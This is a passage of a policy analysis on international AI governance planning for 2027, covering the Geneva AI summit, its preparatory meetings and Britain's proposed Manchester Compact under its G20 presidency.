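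The organisers can also prepare through preliminary events. They approve meetings for a programme called Road to Geneva. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes one in November that dealt with smaller countries' dependence on American and Chinese AI. A similar meeting in spring could bring together the AI safety institutes to choose one test and one threshold, so that ministers would have a draft to debate in June.

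NDTV (2026) reported that the summit will take place back-to-back with AI for Good, an annual UN event that displays practical uses of AI. This could turn the Geneva summit into another trade fair. It could also help, if companies show their products at AI for Good and leave the summit's two days for negotiation.

Rösti said in July that the Geneva summit should also emphasise the participation of developing countries, and that AI governance should be "operational", according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). For a country with few AI specialists, an operational result might be a named contact at a safety institute and a promise of incident warnings within a day. Both are easy to check and would require little from richer countries.

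### The G20 in Manchester, December 2027

Britain wants to take the subject to national leaders six months after Geneva. Andy Burnham told the UN in September 2026 that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for safe AI development, as NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026) reported. By the end of November the plan was called the Manchester Compact. Its proposed contents include human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

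Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. According to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026), he recalled that the G20 had formed small working groups to set principles, which each country then put into practice. This approach combined small negotiating groups with a wider forum. In 2009 the G20 leaders also created the Financial Stability Board, which has permanent staff in Basel and reviews whether members carry out agreed reforms. Governments have no equivalent for AI. The comparison has limits because banks already reported their capital in money and regulators already had legal power over them.

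The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the EU, and its leaders can commit whole governments. But it works by consensus, so the United States, China or Russia could block a strict text. South Korea, which hosted the second AI summit, is due to lead the group in 2028, so a British team could hand over unfinished work to a government that knows the subject.

Britain has decided to seek this agreement before passing a dedicated AI law, although members of parliament want stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). International rules would reach more developers and give companies less reason to move abroad. But if Britain waits for them, it can't act until the most reluctant G20 member agrees. While the talks continue, Britain could pass a law requiring models sold there to be tested before release,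 and present it in Manchester as its national commitment.

The 2027 calendar would let governments divide the work. They could discuss a draft at the UN dialogue in May, AI ministers could settle the tests and thresholds in Geneva in June, and leaders could adopt them in Manchester in December. But each host could use the next meeting as an excuse to postpone a decision. To make that harder, Switzerland could end its summit by publishing a list of every unfinished promise, with the official responsible and the due date.
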